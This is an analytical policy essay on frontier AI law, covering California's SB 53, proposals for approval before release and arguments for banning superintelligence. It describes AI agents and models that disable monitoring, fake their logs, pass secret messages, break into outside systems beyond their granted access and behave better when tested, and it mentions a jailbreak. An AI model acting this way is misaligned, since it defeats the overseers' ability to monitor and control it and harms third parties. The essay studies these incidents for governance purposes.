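SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. SB 1047 would have required companies to determine whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to keep a way of shutting it down and to hire outside auditors every year, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the bill would also have prohibited some releases and set up a regulatory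 board. SB 53 drops all of these provisions except a version of the first. It requires large developers to assess whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk, by methods they choose, and to publish summaries of the results.

Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But SB 53 has the same limit, since it applies only above a compute threshold. It differs more from the vetoed bill in what it requires of companies. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". SB 53 follows the trust part of that advice more closely than the verification part.

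Amendments in the last weeks before passage weakened the bill further. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower section, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). As passed, that section protects only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger even if the company has broken no law. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Winshell criticized this narrowing in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

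SB 53 is better designed than SB 1047 in how it defines the models it covers. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock use this case to argue against fixing thresholds in statutes. SB 53 drops the cost test and requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, though the legislature still has to enact them.

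### One incident under SB 53

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue uses its newest frontier model to write code and manage its computers. On 1 March 2027, engineers discover that the model has been disabling the software that monitors it and writing false log entries. While it was unmonitored, it gave itself access to the control systems of an electric utility, one of the company's customers. There has been no damage or injury.

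The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". SB 53 lists four kinds. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with the model's weights, death or injury after the company loses control of the model, and catastrophic harm. The fourth applies if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, did so outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and thereby showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Access to a power grid probably meets that standard, but the company's own lawyers make the first judgment.

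If they decide that the incident qualifies, the company must report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. If the model had been about to cut power to a hospital, the company would have had 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report to the state must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The company does not have to hand over logs, explain the cause or describe a fix.

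The office must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. The public cannot get the report through a records request. The incident would appear only in the office's annual summary, probably in January 2028, without the company's name.

SB 53 doesn't let the office shut the model down, inspect the company or delay its next release. The attorney general can sue if the company reports late, makes a misleading statement or breaks the framework it wrote for itself, but a $1 million penalty is what a company of this size earns in a little over four hours. If the framework promised to suspend any model that disabled its monitoring, continuing to use the model would be a violation, but if it promised only to review such incidents, the company could hold a review and keep using the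 model.

The state could still use other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place. A prosecutor could sue for unfair competition or public nuisance and ask a court to order changes, but would need much more evidence than the report contains.

### What the first year produced

As supporters hoped, the duty to publish has at least once let outsiders check a company against its own commitments. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released three models, including GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing any of those ratings. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of at least three violations, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.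 OpenAI had published assessments under an older internal policy, but the Midas Project said that policy does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied.

Even if the allegation fails, an outside group could use public documents to compare a company's promise with its conduct. Wang and colleagues often could not do that with the 2023 promises. The possible penalty is small, though, at $3 million if each release counts as one violation.

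Incident reporting has gone much worse. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The damage was far below $1 billion and nobody was injured, so the break-in did not qualify as any of the three kinds of incident that require harm.

It is less clear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the agents' deception. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations appears to cover only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A court might therefore decide that the exclusion did not apply, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state would still have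 to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Mission Local found that SB 53 also missed several other cases of AI systems getting into outside organizations' computers, at Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, because SB 1047 defined safety incidents more broadly. But companies might have challenged it in court or read its terms as cautiously as the state now reads SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

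Widening the definition would fix only part of the problem, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned what had happened days later, from Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office makes this point in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened its November suit against OpenAI. A company that does not watch its models closely will find fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

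OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to close this gap by strengthening the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In a LinkedIn post, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. These requirements would go beyond reporting.

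According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the most revealing number so far, and it became public through the lawsuit. The office also alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The complaint's cover page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

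OpenAI voluntarily let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the break-in, but it let them examine only 18 days of activity, even though it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the failure. SB 53 does not require companies to admit outside investigators. The Office of Emergency Services is due to publish the first official figures on incidents, without company names, from January 2027.

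### Can disclosure stop a dangerous model?

Many critics think these laws are too weak to matter. A company can publish an honest framework, honestly report that its model is dangerous, and still release the model. Stanford Law School's analysis concluded that SB 53 gives the public only "disclosure of intentions". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Events over the following year largely supported this criticism. A watchdog group found the missing risk ratings, and Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, discovered it.

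Supporters mostly concede the point about power but dispute its importance at this stage. In their Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect evidence from SB 53 to improve the next law. They call SB 53 a first step and say California still needs stronger outside evaluation, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

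Audits are the main proposed fix. Under Illinois's SB 315, an auditor will check whether a company followed its framework, so finding violations will no longer depend on outsiders. But the law, like SB 53, lets the company choose its own commitments, so a company with a weak plan could still comply, as it could under the White House accord. Winter and Bullock would also have auditors judge whether the plan is adequate, which is much harder because it requires a standard for what counts as safe enough.

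The reply about evidence is persuasive as long as the early accidents are small. The Hugging Face break-in was small, and legislators learned a good deal from it about the gaps in SB 53. The reply is much weaker if the first serious incident could be a catastrophe, or if AI improves faster than legislatures can respond. Illinois's audits will not begin until 2028. Amodei, who supported all three state laws, had concluded by June 2026 that reporting was no longer enough and that some models should have to pass tests before release.

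### Do reporting duties grow?

Other critics expect the rules to become too strong, because an agency that collects information about AI will hire staff, acquire powers and look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock describe the worry as giving regulators hammers and finding that they "hallucinate nails". Winter and Bullock themselves warn that regulatory systems are hard to change once established, which lends the worry some support because the warning applies to reporting systems too.

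These critics can also point to state legislation. Illinois added mandatory audits within ten months of SB 53 becoming law, and Pritzker signed the requirement before the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in. New York's new office can write rules without another vote of the legislature. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Reporting duties also cost money.

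But they have not grown everywhere. New York passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California went from SB 1047 to a much lighter law. Legislators have been able to strengthen rules, but companies have also been able to weaken them. The burden is also easier to bear because the states have stayed close to a shared model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template.

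Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials should supervise the agencies closely, and that most of the measures they propose would inform a government without giving it control. Bullock (2026) also argues that if AI improves quickly and the public suddenly demands regulation, companies will be better off if the government knows enough to act precisely. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggest that he is partly right, since keeping the government ignorant would not have protected the company.

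Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has argued for waiting before imposing heavier rules, would give private bodies at least as large a role as government. Winter and Bullock accept much of this, but they note that his plan needs a competent public office to license the private regulators and remove bad ones. Their remaining disagreement is therefore about how much that office should do itself, and all three would have the government start preparing before it knows the answer.

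## The case for approval before release

A government that learns from a company's report that a model is dangerous still needs a way to keep it off the market. Supporters of approval rules want governments to have that power, and they usually cite the agencies that certify aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as examples. The fullest recent statement of the position is Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay, with the framework Anthropic published alongside it, though a year earlier he had asked only for reporting.

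### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei's earlier caution about stricter laws came partly from experience with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on what precautions a more capable model needs. He writes that when a company sets a rigid list of requirements, items of little value can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing. A company can rewrite its policy when that happens, but a law is much harder to change. For this reason he had mixed feelings about SB 1047.

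Amodei changed his view because of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that the model was extraordinarily good at finding the software flaws hackers exploit, as the Al Habtoor Research Centre recounts. He took this as proof that AI had become a matter of national security and that at least one risk was now definite enough to test for.

His argument supports some parts of his proposal better than others. By June 2026, only the cyber risk had clearly arrived. He thought biological risks and serious loss of control might come soon after, so for those he was again asking for tests before there was clear evidence of the risk. The Hugging Face break-in a month later strengthened his case on loss of control. For biological weapons, the better argument is that proof might not come until there is an attack.

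### How the scheme would work

Developers above Anthropic's thresholds would test their models for four risks: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. They would publish the results.

Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to hire an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's proposal would give evaluators the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. They would then publish a review of the company's conclusions and could generally write what they liked, as long as they protected confidential information. METR and Redwood Research had less freedom when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

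Amodei leaves open who the evaluators would be. A government agency could evaluate models itself, or it could authorize and inspect private firms that do so, an approach known as regulatory markets. Using private firms creates a risk of "evaluator shopping", in which developers hire the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers when the stakes are high.

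Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to limit the agency's power to fine developers and restrict models. They could require the agency to go to court for each remedy. In an emergency, it could impose temporary restrictions that would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Lawmakers could also allow the agency to act only after a procedural failure or a finding of significant risk by the developer or the evaluator, and not on its own opinion of the risk. They could also require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

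The word "approval" overstates what this proposal requires, because a new model could be on sale for months before any outsider published a judgment of it. The developer would publish test results when it released the model, but the evaluator would review the company's risk report, which might come out only every six months. The delay matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can't recall those copies the way it can switch off a model on its own servers.

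The security rules cover outside hackers, disloyal employees and distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a copy on a model's answers. Companies would have to hire testers to try to break in, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness the testers found. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic took its definition of an incident almost word for word from SB 53, so its scheme has the same gap that let the Hugging Face break-in go unreported in California.

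Under Anthropic's proposal, Congress could override state AI laws only with a federal law at least as strict as the proposal, and only on the same narrow subjects. Complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits.

### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes because both are valuable and can kill many people if their makers are careless. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that the Federal Aviation Administration first certifies an aircraft's design and all its parts, then separately certifies the factory that will make copies. Certifying the design carries over quite well to AI, since every copy of a model has the same weights and so the same faults.

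The second step has little equivalent, because copying a file perfectly is easy. More serious problems come from the testing itself:

- Aviation has a numerical standard. Engineers must show that a failure that would destroy an airliner is extremely improbable, which by convention means about one in a billion flight hours. They can estimate this from tests of the parts and decades of flight data. Nobody can yet calculate the chance that a model will escape its developer's control, so "significant risk" in Anthropic's framework would rest on judgment.
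- An airplane flies the same way whether or not an inspector is aboard. A model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.
- The FAA takes years to certify a new type of airliner. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so an equally thorough review could end after the model was obsolete.
- The FAA also regulates test flights, for which a manufacturer needs a special certificate. Anthropic's scheme would require no permission for a company to run an untested model on its own computers.

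The FAA's record also shows the risk of letting a company test its own product. The agency had delegated much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. It then grounded the plane for 20 months. An agency with the power to stop a product can still approve an unsafe one, but it can limit the damage afterward by withdrawing it.

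Mark and Scher suggest two other models. The Food and Drug Administration supervises a drug through several stages of development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. Both agencies intervene well before the public is exposed, so their approach better suits a danger that begins inside a laboratory, but it would also impose much longer delays.

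Amodei himself thinks the aircraft comparison will eventually stop fitting. He thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and that governments may then need harsher measures. He does not name the measures or say what would trigger them. His one example is a severe biological risk, where attackers have a large advantage over defenders. In June he warned against getting "ahead of ourselves", but by September he was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

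### Earlier plans in Congress and California

The idea had already come up several times in Washington. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of ability. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. In 2024 a group led by Senator Mitt Romney proposed federal review of frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks before release. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing program and fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing one without taking part. None of these plans became law. At the state level, CSIS found that the strictest bills had failed, while modest ones that followed existing industry practice had passed.

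California has moved partway toward approval before release. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

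SB 813 was originally closer to approval before release. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies that could certify models as safe and withdraw the certificate if a model fell short. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This presumption gave developers a reason to seek certification, but legislators dropped it. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the current framework as voluntary, so developers can still decline outside assessment.

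Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom told state agencies to consider making them much stronger. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice by 16 November on stationing independent verifiers inside AI companies, having them check companies' safety reports, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and making companies report more kinds of loss of control. It also brought forward the deadline for the verifiers' application rules to May 2027. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

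Recommendations released in November went further on one point by proposing that state officials be able to order the immediate shutdown of an AI system they considered dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The recommendations were still proposals in December 2026.

### How Washington began controlling releases

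The federal government meanwhile gained a kind of approval power without a new law. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directing agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".

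The 30 days would therefore run before even a limited early release, and the public might wait longer. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order stated that nothing in the section authorized mandatory licensing. It also provided for much less testing than Anthropic wanted, because the order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities.

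Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners, against two Anthropic models. One, Claude Fable 5, had been on sale for three days (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). It was a version of the other model, Claude Mythos 5, made for the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a chaotic ban on foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans too.

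The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the jailbreak got the model to identify security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic added a safety filter, the Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested it, and the models became available again on 1 July.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials. Steptoe put the number at about 20 organizations, all approved by the White House, and noted that others had no way to apply. OpenAI said the arrangement should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's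 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote that article and another on the subject in October for the legal publication Lawfare. In both, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Dean Ball, who is much more skeptical of regulation, had reached the same conclusion in June. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that nobody, apparently including the officials granting licenses, knew what a company had to do to get one.

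"Licensing" describes the request's effect better than its legal status. OpenAI broke no law by releasing a model and could have refused the request. But the government had just forced a competitor's two best products off the market, so OpenAI might reasonably have treated the request as an order.

Under Anthropic's own scheme, the government might have handled Fable differently. An agency limited to the listed violations could not have acted just because the jailbreak alarmed officials. It would have needed an evaluation showing a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on. If a court had to approve the restriction, the government would also have had to explain to a judge why one demonstrated flaw was enough to justify it. This process would have been fairer to Anthropic, but it would probably have delayed the response to a real danger.

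### Free speech and the need for a statute

Some lawyers expect approval rules to conflict with the First Amendment, which makes courts very suspicious of any requirement to get permission before speaking. Software can count as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to publish his encryption program abroad. He won twice, but the appeals court then withdrew its ruling for a rehearing that never took place, so the case set no binding precedent.

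Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the weights. People read source code to learn how a method works, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that mean almost nothing to a human reader. But a ban on the model would also stop people from using it to write text, which is probably protected too. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unsettled and would build speech protections into any licensing law either way.

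The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which allowed states to review films before they were shown only if the censor had to decide quickly and go to court to stop a film. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue resembles this procedure. Limiting review to the four listed risks also helps, since a narrow standard leaves officials less room to punish a developer for its model's political answers.

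Licensing research would be much harder to defend. The government could try to classify dangerous AI discoveries, as it does nuclear weapons research under the Atomic Energy Act. But Mark and Scher warn that courts would presume this unconstitutional unless the government proved a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. So a law could require approval for a model that automates AI research, but it probably could not stop a professor from publishing the method behind it.

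Whatever the courts decide about speech, a mandatory system needs legislation from Congress. Just Security's analysis of the June order argued that courts would quickly block a permit requirement with no plausible basis in statute. Export controls do have a statutory basis, which may be why the administration used them. Mark and Scher consider administrative law the largest obstacle to approval rules, partly because agencies must follow slow procedures to write regulations. Companies might be selling a new generation of models by the time an agency finished a rule about the previous one.

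### Capture and Anthropic's own interest

Approval rules can protect the companies they regulate from competition. Anthropic already tests its models for most of the listed risks and publishes the results, so its proposal would make competitors take on many costs that Anthropic already has. The proposal would also require developers to secure their model weights. Anthropic keeps its weights private, but a company that gives its weights away could not comply. Anthropic has promised "substantial financial backing" for the proposal. Testing may still be a good idea, but legislators have good reason to ask competitors and outside experts what the tests should contain.

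The financial thresholds reduce this problem, though a fast-growing start-up could suddenly cross them. Anthropic has also supported limits that hurt it. The government blocked its two best models the day after Amodei published his essay, and he then proposed stricter rules in the autumn. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, but called what the administration had built "the worst version" of licensing.

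The choice of evaluator may matter more than the thresholds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common industry fund, and either would address this weakness. Both measures are optional in its framework, and an approval law that left them out would be much easier for companies to capture.

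### Political favoritism

An official who can hold up a release can ask for other things in return for approving it. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warns that an administration could begin with reasonable safety conditions and end up restricting speech. Even a short delay would give officials a lot of leverage because, according to Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), AI companies depend on the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink.

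Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what this could look like. The company refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models because it wanted to rule out domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred defense contractors from using its technology. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work around the same time.

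Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, which was made under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The majority agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any developer that updates its models has that ability, so a government could use the same reasoning against almost any developer.

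The June withdrawal looks suspicious against this background. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer said the administration's priority seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later counts against that theory. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took it as a sign that the policy applied to the whole industry. Officials may simply have feared what the models could do, but the public cannot tell because it has not seen the rules.

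The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In early November the administration was still refusing to release any information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Conner imagines only one political party getting early access to a model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under a secret framework outsiders would not know if it had.

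Some secrecy about the tests makes sense, because companies could train their models to pass a published hacking test and criminals could use it as a guide. But Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the tests classified while publishing a threshold, based on computing power or abilities, so that developers at least know whether the government will review their models.

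Supporters of approval can fairly cite this evidence too. The abuses that critics say an approval law would invite became possible without one, through export controls, procurement rules and informal requests. Conner proposes a statute that would let the executive temporarily restrict a model but would require disclosure and let the company go to court. The statute would not restrain an administration determined to ignore it, and it would give later administrations a permanent power to restrict models. It would still improve on the system of 2026, in which a company did not know what standard it had to meet.

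### Who would do the testing?

An agency also needs people who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and most of them work for AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's plan and found that some of the evaluation methods are missing too. Anthropic admits that the independent evaluation industry is immature, yet it would give developers only six months to hire from it. If several companies needed a biological weapons specialist at once, they might have to share the same few people or hire less qualified ones.

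Anthropic would use public or pooled money to train more evaluators, and would eventually have a government agency do some of the work. A legal requirement would also create steady demand, which should attract people and investment. This is a reasonable plan over several years. In the meantime, evaluators might miss a danger, and their approval could make customers and officials less careful.

The shortage also makes it harder to guard against favoritism. An agency that is not allowed to act on its own assessment of risk has little room to punish a political enemy. But if an underqualified evaluator decides that a dangerous model is safe, the agency can object only to the evaluator's qualifications, time or access. Giving officials more discretion would let them correct such a mistake, but also falsely claim that an evaluator had made one. Both choices look risky in December 2026, because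 there are few experienced evaluators and the administration has already been accused of retaliation.

### Dangers that arise before release

The hardest objection to answer is that a check at release comes too late for some of the risks on Anthropic's own list, as it would have for the Hugging Face break-in. A company that uses a model to automate its research will get most of the benefit, and create most of the danger, before it sells the model.

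Anthropic's framework partly covers internal models. A company's risk reports would have to include any internal model substantially riskier than those it sells, and the evaluator would have access to the company's most capable models. But the agency's main remedies concern deployment, and a report every six months would do little to stop an attack that takes only days.

Approval could start earlier. Mark and Scher discuss requiring permission before training begins, and the Sanders-Casar bill would have companies submit their plans before development. Officials could not test a model that had not been built, so they would have to judge the company's precautions and its forecast of what the model will be able to do, and such forecasts have often been wrong.

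Newsom's idea of putting verifiers inside the laboratories would avoid that problem, since they could examine models while the company was still building and using them. It would also make the proposed kill switch more useful, because OpenAI discovered the July break-in too late to switch anything off. Verifiers on site might have asked about the irregularities in May. However, the order mentions only "periodic" audits, and a verifier who visited in April would have been too early to see them.

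## The case for prohibition

People who want to ban superintelligence think even a verifier inside the laboratory could come too late. They believe nobody could safely build such a system to test it, so the law has to stop companies before they start building one.

### The argument and its premises

Most versions of the argument have four steps:

1. Nobody knows how to reliably control an AI system that is much more capable than the people supervising it.
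2. If such a system did escape control, people might never regain it.
3. Competing companies won't hold back on their own, even if their leaders accept the danger.
4. Governments should therefore make it illegal to build superintelligence until someone has shown that it is safe.

The evidence about control comes from systems weaker than a superintelligence. By early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Engineers can only close the security gaps they think of, and a superintelligence would be better than they are at finding the others. This weakens the optimistic reply that these incidents were partly failures of ordinary computer security, which companies know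 how to improve.

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares developing superintelligence to the first nuclear test. Before that test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne says that no one can do a similar calculation for superintelligence and that there is "no technical means in sight" to control it. He is right that no one can do the calculation, but this also means that no one can show the risk is high.

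Many researchers hope to use AI to supervise stronger AI. This might work, but safety research would have to keep up with the systems it is meant to control. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* that automated AI research could outpace developers' ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards, though it adds that progress could slow down.

Browne argues that building superintelligence could be irreversible because the system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could copy itself, improve itself and resist being shut down. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, add that developers can practice their methods only on systems too weak to take over. The first system strong enough to take over would therefore be the first real test of those methods, and if they failed, developers might not get another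 chance.

One possible reply uses Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power. An intelligent system would still need money, machines and people's cooperation to gain power, and smaller failures would probably give some warning. This reply is reasonable if people act on the warnings, though the Hugging Face agents took power that nobody had given them.

The premise about competition has the best support. Sanders's office quotes promises from Meta to "stop development" and from OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. The office says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up its promise. Each company also decides for itself when its promise applies, and one that stopped alone would lose customers and staff while its rivals continued. Hassabis and Amodei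 have more or less said this by supporting a slowdown only if others join.

Competition is a reason for any binding rule, including an approval law, so the argument for a ban also needs the premise that testing a finished system comes too late. Stuart Russell, who supports a prohibition, describes it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". On his reading, a conditional ban is an approval law that applies before a system is built, and no company can meet its requirements yet.

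### Extinction, risk and consent

Supporters of a ban disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the most extreme view. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue that developers can't choose a model's goals precisely because they grow it through training instead of designing it. They also argue that a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours would take the energy and materials people need to live, even if it hated no one.

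Others are less certain. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that rapid self-improvement would be "likely to cause everyone to die, but perhaps it goes well". The AI company employees who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill also differ on how likely a catastrophe is. According to Fortune, Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

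A person can support a ban without thinking extinction is likely. Suppose that superintelligence built today had a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that research during a ban could reduce this to 1%. With 8 billion people alive, waiting would save 320 million lives on average. If superintelligence would save 20 million people a year from disease, a wait of up to 16 years would still be worthwhile, even counting only people alive today.

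These numbers are invented, but they show what the disagreement depends on. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer wait. Anyone who doubts that the research would reduce the risk has no reason to support a temporary ban, only a permanent one or none.

Some supporters of prohibition object mainly that nobody asked the public. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, says AI companies never asked humanity "if this is OK". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. People who object to being replaced would still object if superintelligence were proven safe.

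### The 2025 Statement and its two conditions

The early signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement was worded so that all of them could sign it. It calls for a prohibition and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support building it, which the Statement calls "buy-in".

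The Statement doesn't say who would decide when either condition has been met. On the scientific condition, governments could turn to the United Nations' panel of 40 AI scientists or to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. Both summarize evidence, and neither has the authority to lift a ban. Many of the people who know the most about frontier models also work for companies that would profit if the ban were lifted.

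It is also unclear how much agreement would count as broad. Even if 80% of experts thought the control problem was solved, the other 20% might expect a catastrophe, and few people would board an airplane that a fifth of engineers expected to crash. AI researchers would have to agree about a system that nobody had built, using theory and experiments on weaker models, whereas climate scientists reached their consensus by measuring the planet itself.

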